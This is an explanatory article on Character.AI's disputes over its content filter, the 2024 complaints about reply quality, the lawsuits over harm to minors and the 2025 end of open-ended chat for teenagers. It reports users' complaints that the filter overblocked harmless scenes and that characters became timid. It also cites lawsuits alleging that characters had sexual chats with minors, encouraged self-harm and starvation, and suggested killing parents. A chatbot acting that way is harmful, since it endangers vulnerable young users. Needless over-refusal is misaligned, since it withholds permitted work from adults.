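# Character.AI: disputes over its content filter and the user backlash against its restrictions

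## What is Character.AI, and why did users fight its filter on sexual content?

Character.AI is an American website and phone app where people chat with characters such as Sherlock Holmes, Albert Einstein, an English teacher or a romantic partner invented by a user. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, generates the characters' replies. Users have argued with the company since the service's first weeks in public, at first over what the characters may say, and later over the quality of their replies and who may talk to them. The first long dispute was over sexual content. An automatic check, which users call the filter, blocks messages that break the company's content rules. Thousands of people wanted a toggle that would let adults turn off the filter on sexual content.

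Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021, according to The Decoder. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google kept to itself while it developed safeguards, and they left because they wanted the public to have the technology. They opened a test version on 16 September 2022, according to Know Your Meme. A few weeks later, in *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, Shazeer said he had in mind the "millions of people who are feeling isolated or lonely".

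Anyone with an account can make a character by filling in a form with a greeting, a description of the personality and a longer "definition" with background and scenes, then choosing a picture and a voice. Makers can also publish their characters for strangers to use, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. One shared model reads these forms and improvises each character's replies, so a change to the model or the filter can affect millions of characters at once.

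In 2023 The Decoder reported that Character.AI had 16 million characters, about 5 million app users and more than 200 million visits a month. Its early intended uses included travel planning, programming advice and language lessons, but users found others. Some played text adventures or made characters based on dead relatives. A large share came for romantic role-play, fiction that the user and the character improvise line by line. Others wanted company or help through a difficult time.

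Character.AI's terms set the minimum age at 13, or 16 in Europe and the UK, according to *Age Restrictions (13/16 Minimum)* from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' rules. Teenagers and adults therefore used the same product.

Investors funded the service for its first months. In April 2023 the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2023) described it as free and without revenue. In May the company began selling c.ai+, a $10 monthly subscription that let people skip the waiting room and get faster replies. The Decoder's list of perks did not include a looser filter. Heavy use was valuable even without revenue, though. *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), named companionship as the company's goal and praised products that feed user engagement back into the model to improve it.

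### How the filter works

The company's community guidelines, as recorded by ConductAtlas, forbid pornographic content and nudity, as well as criminal material such as grooming and child abuse imagery. In 2023 the terms of service banned "vulgar, obscene, pornographic" content, according to Nerdschalk's *Can You Get Banned From Character AI?* Neither passage mentions romance. A kiss is presumably allowed and an explicit scene is not, but many love scenes in novels fall between the two, and a program has to classify them without a clear rule.

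According to ConductAtlas's summary of the guidelines, the company enforces these rules with automated tools, human reviewers and restrictions built into the models themselves. Users could seldom see the reviewers or the training, but they could see the filter at work in a chat. Roughly, as the model wrote a character's reply on the screen a few words at a time, a second program, called a classifier, read the growing text and estimated how likely it was to break the rules. If the estimate was high enough, the writing stopped and the text disappeared.

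That sequence comes from SquidHat's *Feed The Machine* (2024), an anonymous dossier whose writers plainly loathe the company, so it needs support from other sources. The company's guidelines, as quoted by ConductAtlas, partly support it. They state that classifiers "filter out sensitive content from our model's responses", with stricter ones for under-18s. The notice shown to users, reproduced in Robo Rhythms' *Character AI Filters are Ruining the Fun*, is also consistent with it. It reads, "Sometimes the AI generates a reply that doesn't meet our guidelines." By also inviting users to report a "false positive", the company openly admits that the filter makes mistakes.

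According to SquidHat, the early filter checked only the character's reply, not the user's message. This explains some of the anger, because a person could write an innocent line and lose the answer over words the model had chosen. By the end of 2024 the company was filtering both sides of the conversation. It told TechCrunch that when its classifiers found rule-breaking language in a user's message, the system removed that language from the chat. ConductAtlas' *User inputs blocked for Terms violations* (2026) shows that the current terms provide for the same thing, and quotes the notice telling users that a message "may not meet our community guidelines and wasn't sent".

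It is unclear whether a block brings any further penalty. SquidHat wrote in 2024 that it did not. The undated petition *Remove the "Timeout" Feature on Character.ai* complains of a 24-hour lockout after a single offence.

ConductAtlas observes that the company's Safety Center page gives neither the criteria for a block nor the threshold at which one happens. The threshold matters because a classifier of this kind usually gives each text a score, and the company has to decide how high a score triggers a block. The clauses quoted above from the terms and guidelines do not give an error rate either. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many harmless messages the filter stops, which was the main dispute between users and the company.

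### The quarrel of 2022 and 2023

Complaints about restrictions began within weeks of Character.AI's opening, although people often date the dispute to 2023. By October 2022 the company had removed a Hitler character and tried to take racial bias out of the model. These early complaints were about politics, not sex. One tester complained to the company of "techno-globalist feel-good doublespeak", The Spokesman-Review reported, and others disliked the characters' answers on Taiwan.

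The exact date when Character.AI introduced its filter on sexual content is harder to establish. SquidHat, whose research began in 2022, claims that users asked for a toggle as soon as the filter appeared. Better evidence is a long post that the Character.AI team published in January 2023 to answer the demand for a toggle. It appeared on Reddit, the discussion site where many of the company's users gathered. Companies do not usually write at length about a demand that has only just arisen, so the filter most likely started in late 2022.

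Character.AI's team refused to allow pornographic content, writing in a passage quoted by PiunikaWeb that it "will not be supported at any point in the future". In the same passage, the team made concessions that the more heated accounts of the dispute tend to leave out. It called NSFW ("not safe for work", internet shorthand for sexual or otherwise unsuitable material) a large umbrella and said it was still working out where the boundaries lay. It also partly agreed that the characters had become too tame, saying it wanted a broader range that included villains, who "should not always be calm and polite".

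Users were not satisfied, and on 25 January 2023 somebody opened the petition *Make Character.AI Filter free!* (2023), which called for removing the filter in the name of free expression. It shows 2,155 signatures. PiunikaWeb reported that a much larger petition, for a filter toggle, had passed 20,000 signatures by 17 April, after about three months. Sometime in the first half of the year, Shazeer found a protester outside his home in Palo Alto with the message "Free the waifus" (a waifu is a female anime or manga character whom a fan adores).

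A second argument, about the company's motive, started in March. Tong (2023) wrote in the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that Character.AI had "recently stripped its app of pornographic content" and soon afterwards closed a funding round of more than $200 million. Tong quoted a venture investor who said that many leading funds avoid pornography to protect their reputations. Readers could infer that Character.AI had removed the content to attract investors. After publication, a spokesperson replied that the company "does not, nor have they ever, supported pornographic content".

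Both statements can be true. The model could produce explicit text in the early months, whatever the terms of service said, and a better filter would have felt to users like losing a feature. Tong's report shows the order of events and a plausible financial incentive, but not that investors asked for the filter.

Tong's main subject was Replika, a rival companion app that had removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Its users were distraught, and one said it felt as if the company had "lobotomized" his companion. A former head of AI at Replika said sexting had been part of the business model, but the chief executive disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex. Replika had sold romantic partnership to paying subscribers and then taken part of it away. Character.AI's users had less reason to say a promise had been broken, because the app was free and had a written ban on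 sexual content, though they perhaps had as much reason to complain that their stories had been spoiled.

The petitions don't show how many users wanted the toggle. Twenty thousand signatures is a lot, but it equals only 0.4% of the 5 million app users that The Decoder counted later that year. Some signers may not have been users, and the wishes of users who didn't sign are unknown. Other petitions drew little support. *Make Character AI's NSFW Filter Optional* has one signature. *Remove NSFW Filters from Character.AI* is labeled "Victory" and described as having "made change with 1 supporter", although the filter stayed in place.

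Forum threads have the same weakness, since angry people post more than contented ones. They may also understate the anger, because critical posts may have been removed. Nerdschalk accused the company of hiding them, and SquidHat says that a petition for a toggle was the most upvoted thread in the community's history before somebody deleted it. Both accusers opposed the company in this dispute, and neither claim is easy to check now. Petitions and forum posts about Character.AI from 2023 onward show only what the people who wrote and signed them wanted, which may differ from what most users wanted.

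### For and against a toggle

The users' best argument is that the filter also affected people who weren't writing sexual content. One user told 404 Media in 2024 that it frustrated people who like dark material, "because not every story is sparkles and fun". Adults can also legally read and write explicit fiction, and a private story with a machine involves no other person who might be offended. A toggle looked like a fair compromise because anyone who wanted the filter could keep it. *Make the C.AI filter a free option in settings*, a petition with only four signatures, argues that people should be able to set their own boundaries. Nerdschalk noted that Chai, a competing app, already had such a switch, and PiunikaWeb reported that some users offered to pay for one.

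Users who opposed the filter could quote Shazeer himself. "Our job is to just deliver technology direct to users," he said in 2023, according to The Decoder, adding that users "can decide what to do with it". A filter that no adult could turn off is hard to reconcile with that statement.

The main objection to the toggle is that children use these services. A setting for adults protects minors only if the service knows who is an adult. The eSafety Commissioner found that none of the companion services it examined had a reliable way to estimate or check a user's age. They relied on app-store ratings or on the age people declared when they signed up, so children could still reach the adult features. Chai was one of those services, which weakens the case for using it as a model. Regulators had noticed the problem by early 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned Replika over press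 reports that minors could reach sexual content. Lawsuits over harm to minors on Character.AI itself came later.

App store rules were another constraint, because Apple and Google bar pornography from their stores and Character.AI was in both. Offering a filter toggle only on the website would have avoided most of this problem.

The company's ambitions were also a factor. In a December 2022 blog post quoted by Know Your Meme, the founders wrote of "information, education, assistance, mentorship, support and social connection". Nerdschalk reported that the company feared a toggle would attract people who came only for sex. Tong's article reports that in early 2023 the site that sent Character.AI the most visitors catered to a sexual fetish. That makes the fear look reasonable, since a general-purpose product can quickly become a specialised one if its keenest visitors all want the same thing.

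Character.AI itself gave only some of these reasons. In the statements that PiunikaWeb and Tong quoted, it cited its terms and said it had never supported pornography, which restates the rule without defending it. It also stated its aims in the December post. Nerdschalk attributed to it the fear of attracting the wrong crowd. The arguments about age checks and app stores are ones an outsider can make for the company, and they are stronger than its own.

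The filter blocked some messages that the rules allow (overblocking) and let through others that the rules forbid (underblocking). PiunikaWeb reported in April 2023 that users were still having graphic conversations despite the filter. People on each side took the errors they saw as proof that the company had set the filter wrongly. Some arithmetic, using invented numbers because the real ones are not available, shows how both sides could be right.

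In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 messages, 1%, or 10,000, break the rules. A strict filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless messages. A looser filter catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.5%.

| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden messages blocked | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Forbidden messages let through | 500 | 2,000 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 19,800 | 4,950 |
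| Share of all blocks that are mistakes | 68% | 38% |

The strict filter wrongly blocks only one harmless message in fifty, but harmless messages outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1, so two out of three blocks are mistakes. A user who says the filter mostly interrupts innocent scenes is correct. A parent who objects to loosening it is also correct, because four times as many forbidden messages would get through. The looser setting spares 14,850 harmless messages and lets through 1,500 more forbidden ones, a ratio of about ten to one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad one thinks each kind of error is and on who receives the message.

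The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on how many messages break the rules, which may well be more than 1% on a site full of romantic role-play. At 10%, the strict filter would block 95,000 forbidden messages and 18,000 harmless ones, so only 16% of its blocks would be mistakes. The users' complaint would then be much weaker, even though the filter was the same.

A toggle removes the interruptions for adults who switch the filter off, but children who lied about their age can switch it off too. Suppose that 200,000 of the million messages come from accounts with the filter off, that one in twenty of those messages involves a child, and that a fifth of the children's messages are sexual. That makes 2,000 sexual messages in children's chats, four times as many as the strict filter missed among users of all ages. If better age checks cut the children's share to one in a hundred,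 the number falls to 400.

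## Did the safety changes of 2024 and 2025 make the characters worse?

In late June 2024, many people on Character.AI's Reddit forum complained that their characters had become curt, forgetful and all alike, problems that a filter toggle would not have fixed. The safety measures that the company introduced after a mother sued it over her teenage son's death cannot have caused these complaints, because she sued in October 2024, about four months later.

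### The complaints of June 2024

The fullest account is 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*. A 28-year-old woman who posts as bardbqstard talked to several versions of Astarion, a character from the game Baldur's Gate. She said that around 22 June they began to get stuck in loops, asking if they could ask a question, or announcing an action and never carrying it out. They remembered only the last one or two messages. She used to pick whichever version she felt like talking to, but now they all seemed the same to her.

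Other users got no response to romantic scenes, or had to work much harder to move a story along. One user who role-played with Juri Han, a fighter from the game Street Fighter, complained that the character would no longer fight.

A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company hadn't made "any major changes" and didn't know why users were having this experience. The spokesperson said the company constantly tests small changes to its features, so some users might have been given a test version that behaved differently. Users could still have noticed a real difference, because a change that looks minor to an engineer can be obvious to someone who spends every evening with the same character.

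Two users said the characters had been especially good just before they got worse. One of them, bardbqstard, said the preceding weeks had brought some of the best replies she had ever had, with excellent memory and unexpected plot twists. One guess is that Character.AI was temporarily testing a better model, so the return to normal felt like a loss. But that wouldn't explain why she found the characters worse than when she first joined.

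### What changed between October and December 2024

Character.AI announced safety measures on 23 October 2024 and more in December, days after a second lawsuit. For October, the table draws on TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. For December, it draws on Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* and The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. All three articles report what the company wrote in its own posts. The information about the check on users' messages comes from TechCrunch.

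| Measure | Announced | Did it apply to adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up with a suicide-prevention line when a chat mentions suicide or self-harm | October | Yes |
| Better detection and removal of rule-breaking text | October | Yes, but stricter for minors |
| Removal of characters that break the rules | October | Yes |
| Notice after an hour on the service | October | Yes, with a plan to stop teenagers dismissing it |
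| More prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person | October | Yes |
| Checks on users' messages as well as characters' replies | December | Apparently |
| Teen model, a separate and more restricted version of the chat model | December | No |
| Ban on editing a character's replies | December | No |
| Parental tools | Promised in December | No |

Most of these measures don't change what characters say. A notice after an hour may irritate an adult, but it can't make a character forget the plot. For adults, only the stricter checks on text and the removal of characters could have directly made a story worse.

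For teenagers, however, the company deliberately changed the replies. The teen model had "more conservative" limits on characters, particularly in romance. The company's rules, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, also restrict teenagers to a narrower set of characters. A 16-year-old in the middle of a love story would have found the characters worse.

Futurism tested Character.AI's suicide pop-up and found that it rarely appeared, even when the testers explicitly said they were suicidal. Weeks later it had hardly improved. If Character.AI applied its other measures as inconsistently, they may have affected fewer chats than the announcements suggest.

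Adults lost characters in late 2024, when Character.AI removed many based on Harry Potter, Game of Thrones, DC comics and Looney Tunes, including some with millions of chats, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back*. The company cited copyright law and its own policies, but did not answer whether Warner Bros. Discovery, which holds the film rights, had requested the removals. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* points out that the company's statement repeated part of its post about safety and moderation. Copyright and safety are therefore hard to separate as reasons for the removals, especially since these heavily affected characters based on Daenerys Targaryen, and the boy in the first lawsuit had grown attached to one of those.

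The purge was also haphazard, removing most characters called "Sirius Black" but leaving "Sirius Orion Black". The removals hurt users who lost a favourite character, but they don't show that the remaining characters' writing got worse.

The complaint about 24-hour lockouts also dates from this time. The petition *Remove the "Timeout" Feature on Character.ai*, opened on 24 December 2024 and signed by 1,062 people, blames a recent update and threatens a boycott. The press reports of the October and December announcements don't mention any such penalty, so the evidence for it is the petition itself. A lockout like this would make adults more careful about what they write, which could well make their stories duller, but it would not change how a character answers.

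Some users also missed a chat model called Soft Launch, which PiunikaWeb (2026) listed in May 2026 among the older models people wanted back. No company post or established news report seems to give its launch date, so the model can't help show whether quality fell in 2024 or 2025.

### Six possible causes

Nobody seems to have published measurements comparing Character.AI's replies before and after the changes. A proper test would send the same messages to the same characters before and after a change, several times each because replies vary at random, and have people rate the replies without knowing which version produced them. Without such a test, the best available method is to work out what users would notice under each possible cause and compare that with what they reported.

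If the filter made the characters worse, replies would vanish or break off, mainly in scenes close to forbidden material. Harmless scenes would suffer only when the filter made a mistake. Adults would notice, though less than teenagers. Some of the June complaints fit this pattern, including one from a user who wasn't writing anything "spicy" and still kept running into the filter. The filter could also make replies blander, because if a user asks for a new reply each time one disappears, the replies that get through will tend to be the tamest. And when the system removes a user's message from the chat, the model loses whatever the message contained. Neither effect explains a character that repeats itself or forgets a harmless remark from three messages earlier.

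A model retrained to be more cautious would give complete but timid replies, even in scenes that break no rule. Juri Han's refusal to fight looks like an example. The company confirmed a change of this kind for teenagers when it introduced the teen model, but announced nothing similar for adults. Its acting chief executive, Dominic Perella, told TechCrunch in December 2024 that he wanted "a much more wholesome entertainment platform", but also told Axios that models like these should be fun to talk to. Neither remark shows that the company retrained the adult model.

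Users may notice a real change in a chatbot but misdescribe it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many people protested that the newer models had lost their empathy. Character.AI's users lacked a test like the one in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), which ran 14 scripted conversations five times each through three OpenAI models and had an automated judge score the 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores ranged from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10, a difference small enough to be chance. But the newest model tested, GPT-5-mini, was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). An automated judge may miss a coldness that a person would feel, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

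Character.AI may have switched to a different or cheaper model, which would affect adults as well as teenagers, and harmless scenes as well as risky ones. The June reports fit this explanation well. A weaker model would probably also follow each character's definition less closely, which would explain why the Astarions became interchangeable.

The company had a reason to save money. In June 2024 it reported handling about 20,000 queries a second, at less than one cent per hour of conversation. In a talk summarised by ZenML, a Character.AI engineer said that without a particular way of reusing earlier calculations "we would be bankrupt like tomorrow". By November 2025 the company had a family of in-house models called Kaiju in three sizes (Ellis, 2025, *Character.AI's Kaiju*), and smaller models are generally cheaper to run. None of this proves that it moved users to a smaller model in 2024.

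A new model can also seem worse to users even when it isn't. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found that GPT-4o's users had spent a lot of time learning its quirks, and that they lost the benefit of this work when the model was removed. People who write characters probably tune their definitions to the current model similarly, so even a better model might play those characters badly at first.

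**Shorter memory.** If the company had cut the model's memory, characters would begin a story well and then lose track of it, regardless of subject or user. This is close to what bardbqstard described. The timing also looks suspicious, because on 20 June, two days before she noticed the change, the company published a technical post about reducing the memory its models need.

The memory in that post, however, is mostly a cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from processing the whole chat again for every reply. Reusing those results doesn't change the reply. The notes in *Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI* (dsdanielpark, 2024) list one technique that could affect recall, "hybrid attention horizons", in which some layers of the model use only recent text while others use all of it.

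But the post described a system already in use, so its publication date is weak evidence of when anything changed. Another of the listed techniques, multi-query attention, dates from the model's original training, according to ZenML. Engineers can't quickly add such a design to an existing model, but they could quickly shorten the stretch of conversation they pass to it. Users would see only a forgetful character. There is no public evidence of whether this happened.

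**Heavy load** is the weakest explanation of the June complaints. Too many users at once would cause delays, queues and outages, worst at busy hours. A strained server normally produces the same words more slowly, so load would make a character duller only if the company sent some of the traffic to a smaller model at busy times. bardbqstard used the app in the evening and very early in the morning, and 404 Media's article mentions no difference between the two.

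Long-time users may tire of a model's habits and complain that it has declined, even when nothing has changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025), a study of a Reddit community of people with AI partners, found that 22% of the discussions about models concerned personality drift within a supposedly stable version.

An experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) also supports this. The researchers asked users of companion apps to imagine an update that left their companion unchanged. Average mourning was 8 on a 100-point scale, but 16 among people who were also told they could go back to the old version. The researchers suspect that the offer made people wonder whether there was a hidden change, and a forum full of complaints could do the same. But boredom usually sets in slowly, and the users in June described a drop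 within days.

For adults, a change to the model or to how much of the chat it receives fits the June complaints better than the filter does, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. The later safety measures clearly restricted what teenagers could do and took some characters away from everyone, but there is no good evidence that they made the adult model write worse.

### What abrupt changes do to attached users

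A sudden change can upset people who are attached to a companion, whatever the cause. The best-documented case is Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, when companions that had flirted with users the day before began answering "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and compared those from before and after the removal. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Only 4 posts mentioned mental-health problems before the removal (0.13% of posts in that period), compared with 63 after it (0.65%). The share of negative posts did not rise like this in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal is by far the most likely cause.

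The share of posts mentioning mental-health problems rose fivefold, which is serious, but more than 99% of posts still didn't mention them. The researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious effects such as depression, and only 34 explicitly described a mental-health struggle. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

Their experiments help to explain why some updates upset users. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their companion. Those whose companion turned cold and rejected them scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, against 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. In another, with 302 users, people scored 21 if the companion only became better at language. They scored 40 if it could now love hundreds of other users at the same time, although they agreed that this made it technically more capable. Damage to the relationship seems to matter more than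 the quality of the product, at least when people imagine an update.

A newer study, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), covers more companies. It lists 30 disruptive changes to companion products, including Character.AI's removal of copyrighted characters and its limits on romance for teenagers. For the 19 changes with enough data, the researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends.

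After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, although the data are also consistent with no increase in suicidal thoughts. If 20 posts in 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 22 would afterwards. The increase was considerably larger when a company removed or restricted something the relationship depended on. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the change, such as a way to export old chats.

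Because these results are pooled, they don't show what happened after any one of Character.AI's changes. Do and colleagues also mostly chose changes that had already provoked complaints, so ordinary updates probably do less harm.

Character.AI's own users sounded calmer in June 2024. When 404 Media asked whether the changes had caused them distress, one replied that the filter was boring but didn't affect them mentally. The user bardbqstard was disappointed, but she had other hobbies and mostly used the app to unwind. She could see how the changes might hurt other people.

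Two people are too few to represent millions of users, and they also seem to have used the app differently from many Replika users. In two surveys by De Freitas and colleagues, 37% and 49% of the Replika users called their companion a partner. Character.AI let people write a story with a character like Astarion or treat him as a boyfriend. Someone writing a story may be annoyed when he gets worse, while someone who thinks of him as a boyfriend may grieve.

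Letting users return to the old version seems to help. In the experiment with the cold companion, it lowered the mourning score from 51 to 39, which was still well above the score when the companion did not change. Replika restored erotic role-play in March 2023 for people who had joined before February. Character.AI later brought back Soft Launch, according to PiunikaWeb, but only temporarily and only for paying subscribers.

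## Why did the company end open-ended chat for under-18s, and how did users respond?

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters within a month. Until then it had relied on filtering teenagers' conversations and, since December 2024, on the teen model as well. In a press release quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company raised the question of how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A better filter can't settle that question, but the company also faced several lawsuits, largely about controls that had not worked.

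### What the lawsuits allege about filters and ages

Sewell Setzer III, the boy in the first lawsuit, was 14 when he began talking to characters from Game of Thrones. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), she alleged that the characters had highly sexual conversations with him, encouraged him to be exclusive and echoed his suicidal thoughts. If she is right, the filter failed to block sexual messages to a child. The company accepted American users from 13, so enforcing the minimum age would not have kept him out.

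Two Texas families sued in December 2024 on behalf of children aged 11 and 17, the younger of whom was below the minimum age for an account. The families alleged that a character encouraged one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

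More families sued in September 2025, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, who was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023. Kentucky's complaint cites a *60 Minutes* report that she had mentioned 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. She died almost a year before the company announced its suicide-prevention pop-up, so her case is not evidence of how well the later measures worked.

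Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's suit in January 2026, so her account was never tested at trial. In the same month Kentucky sued the company and its founders. The state called the filter "clearly ineffectual and reactive rather than preventive", and alleged that until late 2025 the company accepted whatever birth date a user typed in. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the part of the case based on Kentucky's data-protection law alleges a failure to use age gates, parental consent or identity checks.

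The company replied that it was reviewing the allegations. It also pointed to its decision to end open-ended chat for minors, which it described as "going much further than the law requires", according to Legal Reader.

### What got past the filter

Kentucky first filed its complaint with the chatbots' worst replies blacked out, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) described that version the next day. One character allegedly called a user who was unhappy with their appearance "ugly as hell" and told them to starve themselves. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about cutting themselves. In March 2025, a user emailed Character.AI's help center to report that a character had said, "You better throw yourself off the bridge."

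Kentucky dates these chats to 2025, after the company had announced better detection of rule-breaking text. If the transcripts are genuine, the filter failed to block replies that almost certainly broke the rules. Horwitz noted that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the company did not immediately respond. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, but did not give everyone's age.

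Outside tests give more detail about the circumstances. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, concluded in April 2025 that teenagers could easily get explicit sexual role-play from the characters, especially in voice mode. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child, according to Nolan. The company later removed the character.

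A year later Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky described and couldn't. The company may have fixed the problem by then, but one journalist's attempt is weak evidence of that, because replies vary at random and a few chats will seldom reveal a rare failure.

On a service this large, even a filter that rarely fails can let through many harmful replies. According to Kentucky's complaint, users spend more than 2 billion minutes a month on it. If they got one reply a minute, and one reply in a million were as bad as those in the complaint, there would be more than 2,000 such replies a month, yet a tester could chat for weeks without seeing one. The transcripts, if genuine, therefore show that the filter failed, but not how often.

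### Why the company went further than filtering

A filter checks individual messages, so it doesn't prevent a teenager from becoming dependent on a character whose messages are all allowed. One self-described minor wrote on Reddit about spending 13 hours a day on Character.AI, and didn't mention sex or violence. This user's problem was the amount of chat, which seems to be what the company meant to address in its press release.

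Ending open-ended chat for under-18s was a new position for Karandeep Anand, the chief executive. According to Futurism, he had told Wired that the app clearly presents itself as "a role-play and an entertainment", so that users would not get deep into a conversation thinking they had found a real companion.

Outside pressure was probably a major reason for the change. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was asking Character.AI and six other companies how their chatbots affect children. The day before the company announced the change, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill on chatbots and minors. The company itself cited questions from regulators and recent news reports.

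The decision may also have lost the company fewer users than it would have a year earlier. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Anand told TechCrunch the previous safety measures had already driven away much of the under-18 audience. "This wasn't a very hard decision," he said later, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*.

Users had declared an age under 18 on about 2.1 million of Character.AI's more than 21.6 million US accounts, or roughly 10%, according to a court filing by state attorneys general described in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). The real share is likely higher, because a child who wanted the adult version only had to type an earlier birth year. The attorneys general warned that the company may therefore have filed children's data as adult data.

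### How the cut-off worked

The company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then shortened the limit in steps until it reached zero on 25 November. It started in the United States and planned to extend the system to other countries over the following months.

To find minors who had not declared their age, it used age assurance in three stages, according to PiunikaWeb:

1. The company's own system estimates a user's age from login information, activity on the service and data from other companies. The type of character a person chooses to talk to is one of the clues, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.
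2. Anyone the system takes for a minor moves to the under-18 version immediately. An adult who objects can send a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company.
3. If the selfie doesn't settle the matter, Persona asks for a government ID. It deletes the document after a week, and Character.AI never sees it.

Most adults would therefore never have to prove their age. Anand also said the company was working with Google to use the age information in Google accounts, which should reduce the number of adults the system misclassifies as minors.

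A teenager who has lied about their age can still chat as before if the system doesn't detect it. Kentucky alleges that a fake birth date was still enough to do this in January 2026. It cites the December 2025 *60 Minutes* report, whose researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message. They did so after the company announced the change, but possibly before the cut-off took effect.

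A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to tell minors from adults. Suppose 18 million accounts declare an adult age, but one in ten belongs to a minor. A system that catches 80% of these minors and wrongly flags 3% of the adults would find 1.44 million minors and miss 360,000. It would also flag 486,000 adults, about a quarter of everyone flagged.

Minors could still read their old chats and generate images. The company replaced open-ended chat with Stories, which TechRadar tried out for *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. The user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then reads an illustrated story that stops at fixed points to offer three choices. The reviewer found this a bit restrictive and compared it to the "Choose Your Own Adventure" books.

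Stories doesn't let users type messages to a character, which removes most of what made the characters feel like company. It also removes much of the risk, though Kentucky alleges that the stories still depict explicit relationships and violence. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reports that safety advocates were not convinced by the format either.

### Teenagers who grieved and teenagers who were relieved

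One teenager wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," in a post that Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes from the Wall Street Journal. Olga Lopez, 13, said, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." She could still read her old conversations but could no longer add to them. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available.

Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* is the fullest collection of early reactions. Some of the angry teenagers blamed the developers or parents who had complained about the app, and others blamed each other. "If they'd just interacted with AI normally, then this wouldn't have happened," one wrote.

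But several self-described minors on the same forum welcomed the change. One, who called the app a drug and had tried to quit without success, wrote that "having it taken away is for the better."

The user who spent 13 hours a day on the app thought Character.AI had stunted their learning and social skills, but they were also severely depressed and wrote, "It kinda keeps me alive." Both supporters and opponents of the cut-off could quote this post, because it describes serious dependence in someone who might be in danger if the characters disappeared.

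Research on teenagers' Reddit posts helps explain the mixed reactions. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), published before the announcement, found that some teenagers had come to the chatbots because they were lonely or had nobody they dared to confide in, while others came to invent characters and tell stories. The first group would presumably miss the characters more, since Stories is a closer substitute for what the second group was doing.

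A larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), also examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. It drew 9,172 quotations from 2,254 posts on Character.AI's main Reddit forum, more than three times as many as from ChatGPT's. That suggests the problem was a familiar subject among Character.AI's users. But both studies looked for overreliance, so they can't show what share of teenagers had it.

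Common Sense Media found that 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, according to Kentucky's complaint. If the same share applied to the 2.1 million accounts, roughly 250,000 teenagers would have lost a source of support. Common Sense Media accepts that Character.AI may help with loneliness, but considers the evidence shaky.

### Adults who wouldn't show their ID, and adults who couldn't

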